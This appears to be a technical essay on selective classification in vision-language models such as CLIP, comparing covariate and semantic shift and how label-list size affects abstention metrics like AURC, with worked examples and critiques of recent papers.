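# Covariate shift and semantic shift in selective classification, and how the size of the label set changes which one matters

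## How abstention is measured, and the two kinds of shift

Selective classification is the study of machine-learning classifiers that can decline to answer. An ordinary image classifier assigns a class to every picture, however poor the evidence, while a selective classifier abstains on some inputs, which then go to a human specialist or the previous procedure. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rejection rule for a classifier with known probabilities, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group had built a rejection rule into a handwritten-digit recognizer. Today the usual motivating applications are medical diagnosis and driving, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay.

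The inputs to a classifier tend to change after deployment. The change is called covariate shift when familiar classes look different, and semantic shift when inputs appear for which the classifier has no label. Vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text, have reopened the question of which shift matters more. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of class names that the user can lengthen or rewrite. Heng and Soh (2025) conclude in *Know When to Abstain* that with such lists most shifts in practice are covariate. Others reply that any finite list leaves something out, and the disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terminology.

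### Coverage and selective risk

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f takes an input x and returns one of K labels. The selector g returns 1, and the system answers, or 0, and it abstains. In practice g compares a number with a threshold: it computes a selector score s(x) for each input, and g(x) = 1 when s(x) > γ. Whoever runs the system chooses γ, and two quantities describe the result:

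- coverage = E[g(x)], the fraction of inputs that the system answers;
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage, where y is the true label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the error rate among the answered inputs.

To see how the two trade off, suppose a classifier gets seven of ten images right, and we sort the images by score from highest to lowest.

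| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage down to this rank | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.4 | right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | right | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 2.9 | right | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.1 | right | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.4 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 |

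With the threshold at 6, the system answers three images and makes no mistakes. At 4, it answers five and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 0.2. At zero, it answers everything, and the risk is the plain error rate, 0.3. The curve of risk against coverage stays at zero up to a coverage of 0.3, jumps to 0.25 when the fourth image is included, falls to 0.14, and then rises unevenly to 0.30. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

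With thousands of images the curve is smoother. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted one for a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the network answered only the half of the images it was more confident about. By contrast, Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, describe an accurate ImageNet model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose risk never fell below 5% however few images it answered, and rose at low coverage. When they replaced its selector score, without retraining the model, it reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images. A good f can therefore come with a bad s, so it helps to measure them separately.

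### One number for the curve

The usual summary is AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, where lower is better. On a finite test set, AURC is the average of the selective risks at every possible coverage, which is 0.153 for the ten images. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) calls it the widely used metric for selective classification.

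AURC weights confident mistakes heavily. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that an error at rank t\* adds 1/t to the selective risk at every cut-off t from t\* onward, so the increase is largest when few answers have been accepted. The mistake at rank 4 contributes 0.11 to the AURC above; at rank 1 it would have contributed 0.29. The paper recommends a variant, AUGRC, in which an accepted error always adds 1/N to the risk, where N is the size of the test set.

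A raw AURC is also hard to compare between classifiers. Cattelan and Silva give the example of an AURC of 0.05, which could come from a flawless ranking by a classifier that makes many errors or from a random ranking by one whose error rate is 5%. The remedy is to work out both extremes. If the scores are random, the answered inputs are a random sample and the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so the area equals R, the error at full coverage. If the ranking is perfect, every right answer comes before every wrong one. The risk is then zero up to coverage 1 − R. Beyond that point, once a further fraction x of the inputs has come in, all of it wrong, the risk is x / (1 − R + x). Geifman and colleagues integrate this from x = 0 to x = R and get the perfect-ranking area

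A\* = R + (1 − R) ln(1 − R).

On the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the formula gave 0.04800 and the exact sum was 0.04802. The approximation is less accurate with ten images, where the formula gives 0.050 and the exact sum is 0.065.

Geifman and colleagues subtracted A\* from the AURC and stopped there. Cattelan and Silva went on to divide by the distance between the two extremes:

NAURC = (AURC − A\*) / (R − A\*).

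An NAURC of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a ranking no better than chance. The ten images score (0.153 − 0.065) / (0.3 − 0.065), or about 0.38. Values above 1 do occur. If the mistake at rank 4 moved to the top of the list, the ranking would score 1.16, which is worse than a random ordering. NAURC is not entirely independent of the classifier's accuracy. Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores of 84 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate models tended to have lower NAURC.

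Rearranging the definition gives AURC = A\* + NAURC · (R − A\*), which is linear in the two unknowns A\* and R. Both depend only on the classifier and the test set, so a reader can recover the error rate from the published AURC and NAURC of two selector scores, even if the paper doesn't print it.

Heng and Soh report results for DFN CLIP, a CLIP-style model, on ordinary ImageNet images. One score has an AURC of 9.08 hundredths and a NAURC of 0.542, and another has an AURC of 4.83 hundredths and a NAURC of 0.246. Writing the NAURC equation for each score and subtracting one from the other gives 4.25 = 0.296 · (R − A\*), so R − A\* is 14.36. Then A\* = 4.83 − 0.246 × 14.36 = 1.30, and R = 15.7%. As an independent check, the perfect-ranking formula also gives A\* = 1.30 at R = 15.7%. Rounding in the published figures could change R by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

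That implies an accuracy of 84.3%, but in the paper's text Heng and Soh report 80.39% for DFN CLIP and 84.33% for EVA, a classifier trained on labelled images. With an accuracy of 80.39%, the first AURC would have been about 11.6. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), the paper behind the DFN models, lists 84.4% for the large version that takes 378-pixel images and 83.4% for the standard one. EVA's published pairs imply about 88.9%, close to the 88.76% that Liang, Peng and Sun report for it in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024). Most likely, 84.33% is DFN CLIP's accuracy and was printed beside the wrong name. It is unclear where 80.39% came from.

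A recovered R applies to the whole test set. Heng and Soh mix the altered images with the ordinary ones in their shifted test sets, so the 21.3% that the same algebra gives for sketches is the error on photographs and sketches together, and the error on sketches alone must be higher.

### Two shifts and a muddle of names

Heng and Soh's example of covariate shift is a model trained on photographs of cats and then tested on paintings of cats. The correct label is still in the label set, and the model may well predict it. An example of semantic shift is a photograph of an okapi given to a classifier whose labels cover only farm animals, so that any label it predicts is wrong. Adding two okapi photographs to the ten images above raises the error at full coverage from 3 in 10 to 5 in 12, and no classifier with these labels could get those two right. The selector can only rank the okapis low enough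 for the threshold to exclude them.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent. In its example, a bicycle is the unknown category (semantic shift) and night-time changes the appearance (covariate shift), so a bicycle at night would show both.

The literature uses these terms in several incompatible ways. Classically, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Recent work on image benchmarks keeps this strict definition, including *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) and *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026),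 a test collection for vision-language models.

Heng and Soh use a weaker definition, which requires p(x) to change while the support of p(y), the set of labels that can occur, stays the same. When class frequencies change, a shift can meet their definition but not the classical one. Suppose cats and dogs are equally likely to produce a particular blurred silhouette. The probability that it shows a cat is 0.5 where the two animals are equally common, but 0.05 where only one animal in twenty is a cat. The possible labels haven't changed, so Heng and Soh's condition on labels holds, but p(y|x) has changed, so the classical condition fails.

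The classical condition that p(y|x) stays unchanged is awkward to apply to paintings and sketches. A training set of photographs contains almost no paintings, so the data don't determine p(y|x) for them. Calling it "unchanged" here means that people would still label a painting of a cat as a cat.

The term "label shift" has two meanings. In statistics, it means that the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common although its signs don't change. Liang and colleagues instead use the term for inputs whose true label is outside the label set, which is semantic shift. They may have inherited this usage, since the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) writes "semantic (label) shift".

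Later papers still define semantic shift in different ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "label shift" for changes such as reweighted or mislabelled classes and "semantic shift" for new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* defines semantic shift as any change in the label distribution, which, read literally, would include a seasonal rise in pneumonia cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it in terms of the relationship between input and target.

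In practice, a selective classifier faces covariate shift when the inputs look different from before but their true classes are still among the available labels, and semantic shift when the true class is missing from those labels. A change in how often the available classes occur is a third kind of shift, which the dispute over label lists barely concerns.

### Classifying from a list of names

The labels available to a conventional classifier are its training classes, because its output layer has one slot for each. CLIP has no such layer. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training pushes the vectors of matching image–text pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

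*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP classifies an image using a list of labels supplied by the user. The text encoder turns each label into a vector, usually inside a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the image encoder turns the image into a vector too. CLIP multiplies the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector by a constant learned in training, which gives one number, called a logit, per label. A softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total to give probabilities, and CLIP picks the label with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the classes in question. The best original CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

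Because the classes are only text, changing them takes no retraining, but their wording matters. For example, ImageNet has a class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Heng and Soh compute their scores with the template "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo of a", followed by the class name. They hoped this would lower the model's confidence on sketches and corrupted pictures, and it improved their results slightly.

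A vision-language model chooses from a list of names instead of having a fixed output layer, which gives "unseen class" a second meaning. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) note that earlier work called a class unknown if it was missing from the training set. For vision-language models, they redefine it as missing from the finite list of names, which they call the query set. CLIP was very likely trained on internet images of okapis, but it can't answer "okapi" if the list contains only farm animals. Conversely, a user can add the name of a product launched last week to the list, even though no training image showed it.

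Users can check only the list-based meaning. Lin and colleagues note that most leading vision-language models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't establish that a category was absent from it. They also argue that categories are the wrong basis for defining unfamiliar inputs to these models, because the concepts the models learn have no clear edges. This is a fair objection to the training-based meaning, but it has less force against the list-based one, because the list has a definite length.

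### Four scores from the logits

Most of the selector scores in this debate use only the logits, though some others measure an image's distance from training examples. To compare four of the logit-based scores, suppose CLIP is given a photograph of a fox and assigns logits of 30, 27 and 20 to the names "fox", "dog" and "bus", and that we then delete "fox" from the list.

| Score | Definition | With "fox" listed | Without |
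|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | largest probability after the softmax | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Maximum logit | largest logit | 30 | 27 |
| Energy (sign reversed) | logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits | 30.05 | 27.00 |
| Margin score | largest logit minus the second largest | 3 | 7 |

MSP is the standard baseline. Cattelan and Silva note that it is the best possible score if the softmax probabilities are exactly right, which they seldom are. Liang and colleagues favour the margin, which they call the confidence margin and Heng and Soh call RLog. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can reorder the MSP values but not the margins.

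These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real hazard. Once "fox" is deleted, the answer "dog" is certain to be wrong, yet MSP and the margin both rise because "dog" was the closest competitor and nothing else on the list resembles a fox. Liang and colleagues expect instead that no label will be a clear winner when the class is unknown. They would be right if "coyote" were also on the list at 26.8, because deleting "fox" would then cut the margin from 3 to 0.2. The scores for something whose name is missing therefore depend on which other names are on the list.

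### The test images

Nearly all the vision experiments start from ImageNet-1K, whose validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. Its common variants keep some or all of the classes and change how the images look.

| Test set | What changes |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | little by design: new images, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-C | artificial damage to the validation images, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity |
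| ImageNet-R | renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs, selected because a classifier got them wrong |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds |

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Heng and Soh shorten CLIP's label list to match, so both the images and the label list change on these three datasets. For semantic shift, they use images from outside the 1,000 classes, taken from ImageNet-O, iNaturalist (wildlife), and SUN and Places (scenes). Liang and colleagues use OpenImage-O, a set of natural images that shares no labels with ImageNet.

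The covariate variants vary widely in difficulty. Cattelan and Silva tested a ResNet-50, a standard older network, that was 80.8% accurate on the original images. Its accuracy dropped to 69.8% on ImageNetV2, to 67.8% at the mildest level of ImageNet-C, and to 26.5% at the most severe, the level Heng and Soh use. By abstaining on some images, the network could return to 80.8% accuracy on the images it answered. With MSP as the score, it could answer 76% of the images in ImageNetV2, but only 52% at the second level of corruption. Using the maximum logit after normalising the logits raised the latter figure to 59%.

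## The case that large label lists make changed appearance the main problem

Heng and Soh, who derive selector scores from likelihood ratios, give two reasons for concentrating on covariate shift. The first is that researchers have neglected it, whereas unseen classes are well studied in the literature on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the reference data. The second is that the label set of a vision-language model is "large and variable", so most of the shifts such a model encounters in practice are covariate.

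The paper came out in May 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Heng and Soh spend only a few sentences on the claim, which they use to justify their choice of test sets, and they don't count how often either shift occurs in deployed systems. The claim is still plausible, but how widely it holds depends on which of the two adjectives makes it true.

### What the operator has to know

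A large label list helps an operator who can't predict what will turn up. If a wildlife camera's list includes every known mammal species, a picture of an okapi has a correct label even if the operator never thought about okapis. But the operator relies on whoever compiled the list to have included the animal and chosen a useful level of detail. For example, a list that only has "deer" doesn't help someone who has to tell red deer from sika.

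A variable list helps an operator who knows what will turn up. Heng and Soh write that the list "can be adjusted to suit a given task", and in their experiments they adjust it by removing names. A reserve with forty mammal species can list only those forty, so the model cannot mistakenly pick one of the thousands of others. But the operator has to be right that nothing else lives there or wanders in. Adding a name later is easy, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing. The scores may not reveal the omission, since removing "fox" from the invented list of three names raised the margin.

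A label list also can't both cover everything and fit the task closely, because a closely fitted list is short and leaves more out.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, treat the same fact as a hazard. Users define the candidate classes with text prompts when they run the model, so the label space can change along with the images. An adjustable list can remove a source of shift or add one, depending on how much the person adjusting it knows about the images to come.

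### Counting the errors

Let u be the share of inputs whose true class is missing from the list, and e the error rate on the rest. If the system answers everything, it gets all the missing-class inputs wrong, so the overall error rate is

R = u + (1 − u)e.

Here is an invented example, in which an operator tries three lists on the same stream of pictures.

| Names on the list | u | e | R | Share of errors from missing classes |
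|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.453 | 1% |

The last column illustrates Heng and Soh's argument. With 100 names, missing classes cause most of the mistakes, and with 20,000 they cause hardly any. Yet the longest list also has the highest error rate. The formula is equivalent to 1 − R = (1 − u)(1 − e), since an answer is right only if the class is on the list and the model picks it. With the list of 1,000 names, the model gets 76% of the inputs right. A list that included every class in the world would do better only if e stayed below 0.24.

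The share of errors from missing classes, u/R, also depends on how good the classifier is. If the operator keeps the 1,000 labels and finds a model that cuts e from 0.20 to 0.02, R falls to 0.069 and missing classes account for 72% of the errors. The argument is therefore strongest for mediocre classifiers, which seems to weaken it as a claim about where the field is heading.

Heng and Soh's results show the same effect. Their semantic-shift test mixes ImageNet with outside images from iNaturalist, and the published AURC and NAURC values imply that DFN CLIP's overall error on it is 29.7%. Its error on ImageNet alone is 15.7%, so u, the share of outside images, must be about one-sixth. Those images account for 56% of its mistakes, even with 1,000 names on the list. EVA is more accurate on ImageNet's own classes, so its overall error on the same mixture is lower, at 25.9%, and the outside images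 account for a larger share of its mistakes, 64%.

With ImageNet-O, the figure for DFN CLIP is only 20%, because outside images make up about one in 26 of that mixture instead of one in six. These proportions follow from the choice of datasets, so they don't show what u would be for a working system.

These shares assume that the system answers every input. Once it can abstain, they also depend on the selector. Suppose that, in the invented example with 1,000 names, the selector screens out four in five of the ordinary mistakes but only half of the missing-class inputs. Of every 1,000 inputs, 38 ordinary mistakes and 25 missing-class mistakes then get through, and the missing classes' share of the errors rises from 21% to 40%. A selector that screened out a larger fraction of the missing-class inputs than of the ordinary mistakes would lower that share.

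The inference has a larger gap. Even if u is negligible, so that the remaining errors all fall on listed classes, changed appearance need not have caused them. A model can confuse two breeds of terrier in ordinary photographs. In the invented example, e rises from 0.10 to 0.45 even though the pictures never change, because there are more names to confuse.

To separate the causes, let v be the share of listed-class inputs that look different from before, e₀ the error rate on ordinary-looking inputs and e₁ the rate on the changed ones. Then

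e = e₀ + v(e₁ − e₀),

and only the second term is extra error from covariate shift. Heng and Soh's mixture of photographs and sketches makes a good test, since about half of it is sketches and every class is on the list. DFN CLIP's error on the mixture is 21.3%. If the sketches had been as easy as the photographs, it would have been 15.7%. Roughly three-quarters of the error would therefore have remained without any shift, in a test set with far more sketches than most systems will ever see.

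Heng and Soh's sentence is about shifts rather than errors, and it is easier to defend as a claim about shifts, partly because their definition of covariate shift also includes changes in class frequencies. Once missing classes are rare, nearly every shift is covariate by this definition, but we can infer little from that about how much damage the shifts do.

### The fitted list in the experiments

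Heng and Soh's premise that the label list can be adjusted also determines which models they test on which images. They leave EVA out of the tests on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where CLIP gets a shortened list, because EVA was trained only on the complete label set. But an operator can also shorten a fixed classifier's list, by ignoring its outputs for the unwanted classes. Only lengthening the list requires further training, and none of these tests uses a longer list.

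The shorter lists make the results hard to interpret. The published scores for DFN CLIP imply an error of 5.5% on ImageNet-R, which has paintings and other renditions and a list of 200 names, and 10.3% on ImageNet-A. Both errors are well below the 15.7% for ordinary photographs with 1,000 names. Paintings aren't easier to recognise than photographs, so the shorter list, perhaps helped by an easier selection of classes, has more than made up for the change in appearance.

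This affects at least one of the paper's conclusions. Heng and Soh compare EVA with DFN CLIP on the datasets that cover all 1,000 classes. Using the best score for each model, they give average AURCs, in hundredths, of 3.86 for EVA and 5.01 for DFN CLIP. But 5.01 is DFN CLIP's average over all seven datasets, including the three with shortened label lists. Its average on the same four datasets as EVA is 6.43, so EVA's lead is about twice as large as reported.

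Sharma and Dutta also cut the list to 200 names for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and they warn against comparing these results directly with results for 1,000 names. They study conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of plausible names instead of a single answer. They tune the size of the sets on ordinary photographs so that a set includes the right name 90% of the time. CLIP's sets average 11.5 names for ordinary photographs and 26.7 for sketches, but only 5.9 for renditions, again because there are only 200 names to choose from.

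In all of these covariate tests, u is exactly zero and the list contains no extra names. An experimenter can take the classes from a dataset's documentation, but an operator has no such documentation for next month's images. The experiments therefore show how the models perform when the list already matches the images.

### Why changed appearance is hard on a selector

The best evidence for Heng and Soh's emphasis is that abstaining is always right when the true class is missing but often wrong under covariate shift. This has little to do with the length of the label list. *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that a classifier can still get covariate-shifted inputs right, and probably will get many of them right when the shift is as mild as in ImageNetV2. DFN CLIP's error on the sketches alone works out at about 27%, so a selector that rejected every sketch would discard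 nearly three right answers for each mistake it prevented.

Detecting covariate shift is of limited use because a detector could warn an operator that the inputs have changed, but it wouldn't identify which of the changed inputs the classifier has got right. Heng and Soh (2025) introduced ImageNet-CS, a benchmark of six covariate-shifted datasets derived from ImageNet, in the workshop paper *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*. They treated covariate shift as an OOD-detection problem and found that vision-language models, without any training for the task, detected it better than conventional supervised classifiers did.

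Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, looked at how well selectors sort right answers from wrong ones as the inputs change. They plot accuracy among the answered inputs against coverage, and compare the curve with the bound that a perfect ranking would reach. If accuracy at full coverage is a, the bound is 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Shift therefore lowers the bound as well as the curve. If full-coverage accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the bound at 80% coverage drops from 1 to 0.75. A lower curve shows that the selector has got worse only if the curve has fallen further than the bound.

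Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve fell further below its bound as shifts grew stronger. They began with "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them one unit right and half a unit down. They also used CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to small images in ten classes, and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Every true class was always among the labels, so missing classes can't explain the widening gap.

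The two moons dataset shows how this can happen. In its usual coordinates, the shift right and down moves both tips of the upper crescent to the far side of the lower one. Based on its training data, a network trained on the original points will assign high confidence to the wrong class there. Lowering coverage won't remove these errors until the confidence threshold is very high.

Rabanser and Papernot's theory is less decisive than their experiments. They split the gap into parts due to label noise, limited model capacity, poor ranking, finite samples, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. The part due to shift is at most

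sup |E_train[f] − E_test[f]|,

the largest difference between the training and test averages of any function f that the model class contains. They conclude that larger shifts lead to wider gaps. But this is only an upper limit. A switch to a much better camera could change the inputs a great deal and make the ranking easier. The experiments also used conventional classifiers with two or ten labels, and the paper leaves large foundation models mostly to future work.

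There is more direct evidence for CLIP-style models. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective. The main test set was Waterbirds, which pairs land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. The paper used a single threshold on the margin score, with a target of answering 80% of the pictures. The LAION model answered 82% overall, but only 60% for the combination of bird and background it answered least often.

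To test whether the background was moving the score, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird, at the same size and position, onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water moved the margin of OpenAI's CLIP 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. For SigLIP the ratio was 1.39, below the 1.5 they had set as their criterion. They acknowledge that the pasting may have introduced artefacts. Ranking by the maximum logit instead made coverage on Waterbirds much more even, but it raised the overall error among answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points. On NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 categories in six settings, it raised the error by about four points, and for OpenAI's CLIP it didn't make coverage any more even.

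Sharma and Dutta found a similar unevenness between classes. On ImageNet-Sketch, with all 1,000 names available, the prediction sets included the right name for about 86% of the sketches, close to the 90% target. But for 10–12% of the classes the figure was below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance with 50 sketches per class, and for the worst class it was zero. CLIP's accuracy on photographs of a class was only weakly correlated (0.14) with how often the sets included the right name for sketches of that class. Larger CLIP models raised accuracy on sketches from 48% to 61%, but the proportion of classes below 70% hardly changed.

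Abstaining did help. When the system answered only if the set contained five names or fewer, those sets included the right name 88–90% of the time. But it declined between a quarter and just over half of the sketches, depending on the model, even though the label list included the right name for every one.

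## The case that unseen classes remain a problem for any finite list

Miller and colleagues tested vision-language models on inputs whose correct name is never on the model's list, whereas in Heng and Soh's covariate tests it always is. They wanted to test the belief that training on so much of the internet has solved the problem of unknown classes for these models. They accept that the training data cover most objects anyone could think of, but a CLIP-style model can still answer only with a name on its list. Vision-language models therefore still make a closed-set assumption, but it is now that every input belongs to a class on the list, rather than to a class in the training data.

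The argument is hard to dispute because it follows from how the classifier works. But evidence is needed to determine whether lists are incomplete in practice and whether selector scores can identify inputs from unlisted classes.

Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, note that researchers who adapt a model to monitor certain species may leave other animals in the same pictures off the list, either because they are outside the project or because nobody thought of them. Adding the names later may not fully repair the omission. Researchers without labelled images can tune the model on its own guesses. The model then gives listed names to pictures of omitted species, and the training reinforces the mistake. Qin and colleagues found that models tuned this way tend to assign images of omitted classes to listed ones even when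 the complete list is available again.

A system that doesn't require the user to supply class names may still rely on a finite list of them. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) describes a "prompt-free" mode of object detection that matches each object against a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 tags.

### Deleting the right name

Miller and colleagues ran every image in the ImageNet validation set through each classifier twice. In the first run, the classifier chose among all 1,000 names, and they kept the scores of the right answers. In the second, they removed the image's true name and left the other 999, so a husky might be labeled a malamute. Every answer in the second run was wrong, so they didn't have to judge whether an image was truly unfamiliar.

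They then pooled the correct answers from the first run with the 50,000 errors from the second, and measured how well a selector score could separate the two groups. The pool leaves out the ordinary mistakes from the first run. Precision here means the share of accepted answers in the pool that are correct.

They tested CLIP and five similar models. For most of them, they tried three scores: MSP, the raw cosine similarity, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the names. Cosine similarity did worst. With the better scores, a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers gave a precision of 46% to 58%, so about half the accepted answers were wrong. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept at most 11% of the right answers.

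The table gives results for MSP (or the equivalent sigmoid score for SigLIP) at the threshold that keeps 95% of right answers. The last two columns follow from the published precisions and error counts.

| Classifier | Accuracy with all names | Precision | Missing-name images answered | Ordinary mistakes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 46% | 69% | 71% |
| ALIGN | 65% | 48% | 67% | 73% |
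| CoCa | 63% | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| ImageBind | 77% | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| SigLIP | 76% | 52% | 66% | 83% |
| LanguageBind | 78% | 55% | 62% | 66% |

The threshold screens out some of the images whose correct name is missing from the list, but about two-thirds of them still get a wrong answer confident enough to pass. Miller and colleagues also tried longer lists and decoy names made of random letters, but neither was a satisfactory solution.

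### How harsh the test is

Miller and colleagues report that softmax confidence is worse at identifying missing-name errors than ordinary misclassifications. LanguageBind can keep 63% of its right answers at 95% precision when the only errors in the pool are ordinary misclassifications, but 10.5% when they are missing-name errors instead.

Much of that difference comes from the number of errors. LanguageBind made 10,757 ordinary mistakes, against 50,000 missing-name errors. The threshold that keeps 63% of the right answers also keeps about 12% of the ordinary mistakes. If it kept the same share of the missing-name errors, precision would drop from 95% to 80%, even though the score separated both kinds of error from right answers equally well.

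AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on these counts. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen error, so 50% is chance. For the five classifiers that use a softmax, AUROC was 79–84% with missing-name errors and 81–84% with ordinary mistakes, and the two figures were within three points of each other for each model. SigLIP separated right answers from missing-name errors better than from ordinary mistakes, at 81% against 70%. The table also shows that in five of the six models, a slightly smaller share of missing-name images than of ordinary mistakes gets past the threshold.

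Missing-name errors may still be more common among the very highest scores, as Miller and colleagues suspect. The invented fox example shows how this could happen, since deleting "fox" left "dog" with no close competitor and raised MSP to 0.999.

A critic can also object that half of the trials have no right answer available, far more than most systems would meet. Suppose instead that one input in twenty belongs to a missing class, and that LanguageBind's scores behave as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 inputs, the system would answer 708 correctly, make 134 ordinary mistakes and answer 31 inputs whose class is missing. Precision by Miller and colleagues' measure would be 96% instead of 55%, and missing classes would cause just under a fifth of the accepted errors.

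The reply is that the experiment measures how vulnerable the system is to missing-name images, not how often they occur, so the 55% isn't a forecast for any deployed system. The share of missing-name images that the system answers, 62%, is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many such images arrive. An operator with a rough idea of how many will arrive can use it to estimate how many the system will answer.

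The result does depend on what the missing classes look like, which is the critic's second objection. Deleting one class from ImageNet leaves the classes most similar to it on the list. A husky is much easier to mistake for a listed class when the list includes "malamute" than when it contains only vehicles. The experiment is therefore more like a wildlife survey that omits one species of deer than a bird classifier that receives an X-ray.

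### Related classes and working cameras

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much this similarity matters. Researchers had usually listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes and taken the unlisted images from other collections, such as wildlife photographs or close-ups of textures. On those tests, nine CLIP-based methods reached AUROCs of 90–95%, with little difference between them.

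Noda and colleagues built ImageNet-X, which splits ImageNet into 500 listed and 500 unlisted classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to group the classes under 558 parent categories, and divided the members of each group between the two halves. For example, the listed classes include the dalmatian but not the Great Pyrenees. Since both halves come from one dataset, methods can't pick out the unlisted images by differences in photographic style. On this test, the same nine methods scored only 67–81%. One that uses MSP as its score fell from 91% to 74%.

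The critic is therefore right that related classes are much harder, and the effect is probably larger than the ImageNet-X results show. With 1,000 classes under 558 parents, at least 116 parents have only one class each, so some unlisted classes have no sibling on the list. Experimenters can also get this result without deleting names. Noda and colleagues kept all 1,000 names and tested the nine methods on images of other classes, taken from two collections designed to be difficult. The methods scored 60–83%.

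The next tests were on data closer to real use. For camera-trap pictures, the list included 91 animal classes and left out 90 others, along with the "empty" pictures. AUROC ranged from 58% to 79%. For satellite images of buildings and land use, with 31 categories listed and 31 not, AUROC was 51–56%, little better than chance. The method that did best on ImageNet-X did worst on the camera-trap pictures.

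These last results can be explained more simply by CLIP's low accuracy on the listed classes. Without extra training, it correctly identified only 8–15% of the listed animals and 20–23% of the listed land uses, so there is little reason to expect it to detect unlisted ones. The results still matter for anyone who wants to use CLIP on such images, but they don't isolate the effect of a class name missing from the list.

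Noda and colleagues also added altered versions of the images, including renditions and corrupted photographs, to both sides of the ImageNet-X split. Every method lost between four and seven points. Changes in appearance make unseen classes harder to detect, which weakens the case for treating covariate shift as a replacement for the problem of unseen classes.

### Unlisted objects in a scene

The problem is more pressing for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them. A single photograph of a street contains dozens of objects, and few lists would cover them all. A detector can fail by giving an unlisted object a listed name or by ignoring the object, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) distinguishes these two failures.

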